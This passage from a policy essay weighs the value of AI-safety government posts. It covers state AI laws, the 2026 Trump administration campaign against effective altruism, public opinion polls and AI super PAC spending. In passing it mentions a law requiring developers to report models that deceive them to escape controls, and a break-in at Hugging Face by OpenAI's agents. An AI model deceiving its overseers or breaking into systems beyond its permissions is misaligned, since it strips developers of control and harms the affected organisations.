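
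The 2023 forecast now looks about half right. Officials did respond when a model frightened them, even under Trump, but they chose voluntary measures. The forecaster also made a more precise prediction, that there would be rules to uncover deception by 2035, and SB 53 partly fulfills it. The law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe, but it doesn't tell them how to look for such deception.

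### Causing a rule or improving one

If advocates caused most of the binding rules, then many people entering policy would be trying to make governments do something they otherwise wouldn't, rather than improving rules that were coming anyway. This may be worth more, but it's also riskier.

If a rule is worth 1,000 in the units of the formula for a post, someone who raises its chance of passing by 5 percentage points contributes 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Someone who improves the same rule by 20 when it's certain to pass contributes 20. If the rule turns out to be harmful and is worth −1,000, the first person has done 50 of damage, while the second has still contributed 20 by making it less bad. Someone who helps to pass a rule shares responsibility for all of it, including the parts she didn't understand, so she needs much better reasons to think that it's good than someone who only improves it.

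The government decided on Trump's classified tests and the new clearinghouse without waiting for effective altruists, so Tyre's argument for making intervention "smaller and saner" fits the staff who will set the tests' thresholds or choose how the clearinghouse handles software flaws. The argument fits a state legislator's aide much less well if the legislature would never have considered a frontier bill without her.

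Most of the people who brought about the binding rules also didn't hold government posts arranged by outside funders. Wiener and Bores were elected, the sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 were advocacy groups, and Newsom's panel came from universities and a think tank. Staff must have worked on all these bills, and their role may be less visible. But for someone who wants to bring about a frontier AI law that wouldn't otherwise exist, the record so far supports joining an advocacy group or running for office at least as much as taking a fellowship.

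## The political reaction and what surveys show

The advocates behind the state AI laws worked in public, and so did many of their funders. In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. If safety-minded people in government posts provoked the attacks, the harm belongs in the backlash term of the formula for evaluating a post. Those people may suffer from the attacks even if something else provoked them.

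### How effective altruism became a target

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, describes organisations linked to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argues that they push for tougher rules that could make the United States less competitive (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). He made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025.

The company's relations with the government got much worse in February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nolan and Forlini quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission". He seems to be complaining about this dispute.

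The broader campaign followed a call to slow AI development. Jacob Coxon, the employee whose resignation preceded Trump's policy changes, left Anthropic on about 9 September. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay asking developers and governments to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk broadly agreed. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax". By the next day the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

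Newspapers also criticized the movement. The New York Post called it a "wacky cult" and linked it to Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown, and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

The following week a memo about EA was circulating in the White House. Axios obtained it, and Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author is a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The memo is therefore campaign material, not a statement of government policy. The adviser claims that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", mocking the movement's interest in animal welfare. A passage on "The Anthropic knot" covers Amodei's sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and her husband Holden Karnofsky, who once led a foundation that funds AI safety work. The adviser also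 brings up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without tying these directly to Amodei.

Some critics are Democrats. One donor, a technology entrepreneur who has invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous.

### The objections and the replies

One substantive objection is that the movement does not resemble the country. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey by the EA Forum in which 70% of respondents leaned left, 69% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. Respondents may differ from members who didn't answer, but the difference would have to be very large for the movement to resemble the American electorate.

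This objection is stronger against the movement's values than against its factual claims. A 32-year-old philosophy graduate can be right that a safety test has a flaw, but he has no special authority to decide how much risk a retired nurse in Ohio should accept in return for better medicines.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, answered the attacks in a Project Syndicate column, published in Spanish as *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He complains that the memo digs up his most controversial opinions on matters unrelated to EA and never shows that they influenced anyone in the movement. He also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with the movement. In it, 61% would have used the movement's resources to relieve the present suffering of humans and animals, and only 35% preferred long-term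 causes, which then included AI safety. Singer has often said that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction. However, he accepts that concern about AI has grown a lot since 2024, inside the movement and outside it, so the survey probably understates how much AI matters to effective altruists now.

The administration's main argument is that if American companies slow down for a year and Chinese ones don't, China gains a year. According to Nolan and Forlini, officials also worry that a slowdown could bring down the stock market, which AI companies have been holding up. Singer concedes part of the administration's case, saying the difficulty is how to slow down worldwide when no company or country wants to fall behind.

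The strength of the argument depends on the policy. The United States could clearly lose its lead if it halted training, but a month of government testing before release would shrink that lead very little. The argument also fits badly with the best-documented case of EA-linked influence in Washington, the chip export controls. Those controls exist to hold China back, and the Trump administration loosened them.

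Some of the public warnings about China were paid advertising. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, relaying a Wired investigation, reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the industry's main political fund, paid for a social media campaign. In it, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 a video to describe China's AI progress as a threat. A paid argument can still be a good one, but the campaign means that both sides of the debate have well-funded networks.

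The charge of secrecy has more evidence behind it, because Politico reported in 2023 on fellows' funding and on a licensing plan that its author wanted to keep off the public internet. The movement's leaders have mostly responded to a different charge, that it is a cult with a plan. Zachary Robinson told AFP, in the article Khaleej Times carried, that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them sincerely, and that it could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that EA has no spokesperson, even though its story sometimes goes untold as a result. Neither reply addresses the secrecy charge, whereas disclosure would let senators know who paid for the aides in their offices.

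### The Stanford Review's claims of coordination

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed accusation. It claims that effective altruists ran a "premeditated" effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, using the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, an open letter from 1,300 AI company employees, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Its evidence varies a lot in quality.

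| Claim | Evidence offered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups helped with the employees' letter | Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organisational support | Documented |
| EA-linked donors pay for some of the groups | Funders that Encode and the research group Redwood Research have in common | Documented, but a grant doesn't prove that the donor gave instructions |
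| Coxon arranged publicity for his resignation | The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted | Very likely |
| The outside investigators of the break-in belonged to the campaign | Forum accounts, earlier jobs, a marriage and a former relationship | Inferred from personal ties |
| The network planned the whole sequence | The order of events | Unsupported |

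People who want attention for a resignation often talk to a newspaper beforehand, so the 18 minutes show only that Coxon or his friends prepared. The supposed plan depended on the break-in, which was OpenAI's failure and which nobody in the plan could have scheduled. The FRONTIER Act's sponsor and Lori Trahan had already published a draft of the bill in June, but the writers include it in the plan because he introduced it two days after they say OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

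Some of the personal ties are very loose. One of Guidelight's leaders had worked with the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and the writers count this as a link to EA. By this standard, an investigator could connect almost anyone in AI safety to almost anyone else, because the field is small and its members have worked, lived and argued together for years.

The shared funding deserves more attention than the marriages. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote the first independent report on the break-in, and several of Redwood's donors also fund advocacy. The report may be accurate, but an official who wants a second opinion should still get one from someone with different funders, for the same reason that effective altruists shouldn't consult only each other.

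### How worried the public is

Polls contradict the critics who sometimes describe fear of AI as the obsession of a small sect. The most quoted poll is Politico's, which the London firm Public First (no relation to the American political group of that name) carried out in mid-September. Politico's summary was that 63% of Americans think AI could one day destroy humanity, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports. The 63% includes 26% who called the risk only "moderate", according to the breakdown in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

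Other pollsters asked different questions and also found a lot of concern. They include the Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), Rutgers University (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026) and the magazine The Argument (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The table paraphrases their questions.

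| Poll, all 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | How big is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico, same poll | Same | Pause development to reduce the risks, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
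| Quinnipiac, same poll | Same | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Rutgers, August | Americans | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
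| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 US adult citizens | Has the government done too much or too little to regulate AI? | 65% too little |

Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned, but only 27% of voters in The Argument's poll called extinction likely. Both can be accurate, since a person can worry about a house fire without expecting one. The wording of the pause question also slightly favored a pause. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the poll, that option included the statement that AI had already become good enough, which appeals to people who are just tired of new gadgets.

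The public's worries also differ from the movement's. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. In early June, before the summer's hacking incidents, only 6% of voters surveyed by The Argument ranked AI among their top two issues, so almost all of those who thought extinction likely ranked two other issues higher. By November many more voters said AI had affected their choice, but the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so voters angry about their electricity bills would also have answered yes.

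These polls give a legislator good reason to think that safety standards are popular, but little reason to think voters care which tests the standards require. A knowledgeable aide therefore has a lot of freedom over the details, but no public mandate for any particular threshold.

Nolan and Forlini suggest that hostility to AI grew after the administration began its campaign, and cite the Politico poll. But the interviews for that poll ended on 15 September, just as the attacks on EA were starting, so it effectively measures opinion before the attacks. Quinnipiac's polls allow a slightly better comparison. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, the figure was 53%. The attacks don't seem to have changed people's fear of AI much in either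 direction, though so much else happened between March and September that even this is uncertain.

### How few people have heard of effective altruism

Before the attacks, hardly anyone outside politics and technology had an opinion of EA. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 for *Wave 2 of Pulse*. In the survey, 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but the group estimated that only 1–2% really had. Results from the first wave, in 2024, were almost the same.

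In that first wave, *Pulse 2024* found that 51% of people who passed the stricter test of awareness viewed EA positively and 38% viewed it negatively. But fewer than 1% of the 4,890 people in the sample passed, at most about 49 people, so the 51% could easily be off by 14 points either way.

Such low awareness can protect the target of an attack, but it can also help the attacker. In 2025, a donation from an effective altruist would have lost a congressional candidate very few votes, because voters wouldn't have known what the term meant. Many people who learned the name in September 2026 first heard of the movement through the claim that it preferred shrimp to families.

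None of these polls asked legislators or their staff, whose opinions matter most for someone considering a policy job. A chief of staff who has read the memo might turn down a fellow without telling anyone why. She might also misjudge how much voters care, as the senior aides in the 2016 survey did on other subjects. A survey asking a few hundred congressional staffers whether they would host a fellow with EA funding would be far more useful here than another national poll.

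### The super PACs

Both sides also tried to influence who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First launched a few months later to oppose it, and Amodei gave Public First $1 million. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs leaves more of its own money for campaigns.

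Amodei doesn't call himself an effective altruist, so Public First isn't strictly an EA organisation. But it is the most visible channel for political spending in America by people concerned about AI safety, and opponents of effective altruism are unlikely to make that distinction.

By the end of October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, over two-fifths of it for or against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for a House seat in Manhattan. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, although the safety side had spent nearly twice as much as its opponents.

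Leading the Future's victory then hurt its fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew from a planned $25 million donation, and in October the group's only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again. Both networks mostly stayed out of close general elections. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to those races.

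Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit's story appeared, and those backed by Public First won 10 of 17. These win rates are very weak evidence of the money's effect, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. It did badly where it took a risk, as in South Carolina, where it and a closely linked group spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, by different counts, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Graham lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. Public First also backed losing candidates, including several Republicans it supported through an affiliated committee, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

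Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, which partly explains the result without reference to AI. Miller and colleagues attribute part of it to Democratic candidates' attacks on data centres and technology billionaires. Neither they nor NDTV Profit mention effective altruism in their explanations.

Campaign spending also failed to make candidates loyal. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds. By the time he won the governorship of Florida, he supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. But the group may not need many loyal politicians. Its spokesman pointed out that regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and discouraging a few senators is much cheaper than persuading 60.

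The industry also defends its influence by arguing that policymakers need its expertise. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, says in Chalfant (2026), *AI titans influencing regulation*, that excluding the people who build AI would produce "ignorant policy". 80,000 Hours makes almost the same case for putting safety-minded experts in government. In both cases, the experts bring knowledge that officials lack, along with the interests or beliefs of the people who support them.

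### Leicht's warning about narrow money

Anton Leicht's *The Flood*, written in the summer of 2026, argues that money for AI safety advocacy could damage that cause. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers go public, and many of them to want to spend some of that money on AI policy. He expects them to find only a handful of advocacy groups able to use it, most of which share one strategy. If the money arrives "too narrowly and visibly", he argues, it will unite opponents and make politicians suspicious, and it could even make AI a subject that candidates avoid.

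Leicht's example is the draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June, which offered stronger federal rules on frontier models in return for limits on state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the limits on state laws to school shootings and other horrors and left out what the draft would do for safety. Leicht thinks other members of Congress who care about frontier safety but would make concessions to get it now know that safety groups might attack them for trying.

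Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass. He also describes the groups' strategy fairly. They believed waiting would get them a better deal, and they had allied with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists who would never accept this one.

Since then, events have gone better for the groups than he feared. Trahan didn't abandon the subject, and in November she proposed a version that would let stricter state laws survive. The election gave her a reason to do so even if no one had run advertisements, so her proposal doesn't prove that the groups' tactics worked. Candidates didn't avoid AI either, since dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. Of the visible spending, Leading the Future's campaign against Bores most clearly united its opponents.

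Leicht could still be right about the longer term, because Trahan's bill needs Republican votes. A movement that one party regards as an enemy could win arguments inside the other party for years without passing a law. Leicht recommends that donors fund a wider range of groups, including some that appeal to Republicans and some that disagree with the present coalition about tactics. This would make a single mistake less damaging, but it would also produce more groups able to denounce a bill in the name of safety, which was the problem with the June draft.

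### What provoked the attacks

The placement of fellows in government is a poor explanation for the timing of the administration's campaign against EA. Politico described the Horizon fellows and their funding in October 2023, and Trump returned to office in January 2025, but the campaign came only in September 2026. Horizon was still expanding that year. The Stanford Review describes a long chain of events involving company employees, researchers and members of Congress, but no fellows.

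The slowdown call is a much better explanation, since the attacks began within three days of Amodei's essay and repeated the same theme. But it doesn't explain why Trump's allies made Amodei the face of "doomerism" when Altman, Hassabis and Musk had agreed with him. His company had refused the Pentagon's terms in February, and it employed people from the Biden administration. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw him as an easy opponent because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting with the president because Amodei was "a little too weird". The midterms were also seven weeks away, and a campaign against an odd philosophy was presumably easier to run than one against safety standards that most voters wanted.

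Most likely, an existing quarrel with one company gave critics a target, the summer's incidents made the company's warnings believable, and the call for a slowdown made it urgent to discredit them. Safety-minded officials probably contributed a little, since Sacks's phrase describes a whole network of funded organisations and earlier reporting on fellows made one easier to imagine. But if no effective altruist had ever worked in Congress, Amodei would still have published his essay and the Pentagon would still have resented his company. This suggests that *b*, the added chance of a backlash from one more ordinary placement, is small, at least for someone who doesn't hide her funding or leak. It could be much larger for someone from Anthropic, such as Collin Burns, who lost the top job at CAISI in April.

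### What the attacks changed

It is hard to find a policy that the attacks changed. On 29 September, two weeks after the Pentagon's post, Trump presided over the companies' safety accord, and he then created the Super Intelligence Force. TRT Haber's *Trump* reports that some White House officials privately worried about Trump's apparent indifference to the dangers. The accord was voluntary, but the administration had opposed binding rules long before September, so its voluntary status can be explained without the attacks. Members of both parties in Congress formed an AI safety caucus in November.

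The attacks may have had effects that nobody has recorded. An agency can quietly stop hosting fellows, and a Republican aide who worries about AI may decide to say less about it. Singer fears that Trump will make AI safety a partisan issue, as he thinks happened with climate change, and that this will make international cooperation impossible. In the Politico poll, taken in mid-September, 61% of Trump's 2024 voters and 72% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 44% of Trump's voters and 58% of Harris's favoured a pause. If those gaps have doubled by 2028, Singer will have been right that the issue would become more partisan, whatever the cause.

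A backlash can make a post less valuable even if the person who takes the post did nothing to provoke the backlash. In the starting case for the formula, the post was worth +1.5, with a one in ten chance of involving work on a decisive rule. If hostile agencies gave such work to other people and the chance fell to one in twenty, the post would be worth 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 − 0.5 = +0.5, even though *b* is zero. The loss would be greatest in agencies that answer to the president, and probably much smaller in the office of a Democratic committee chair.
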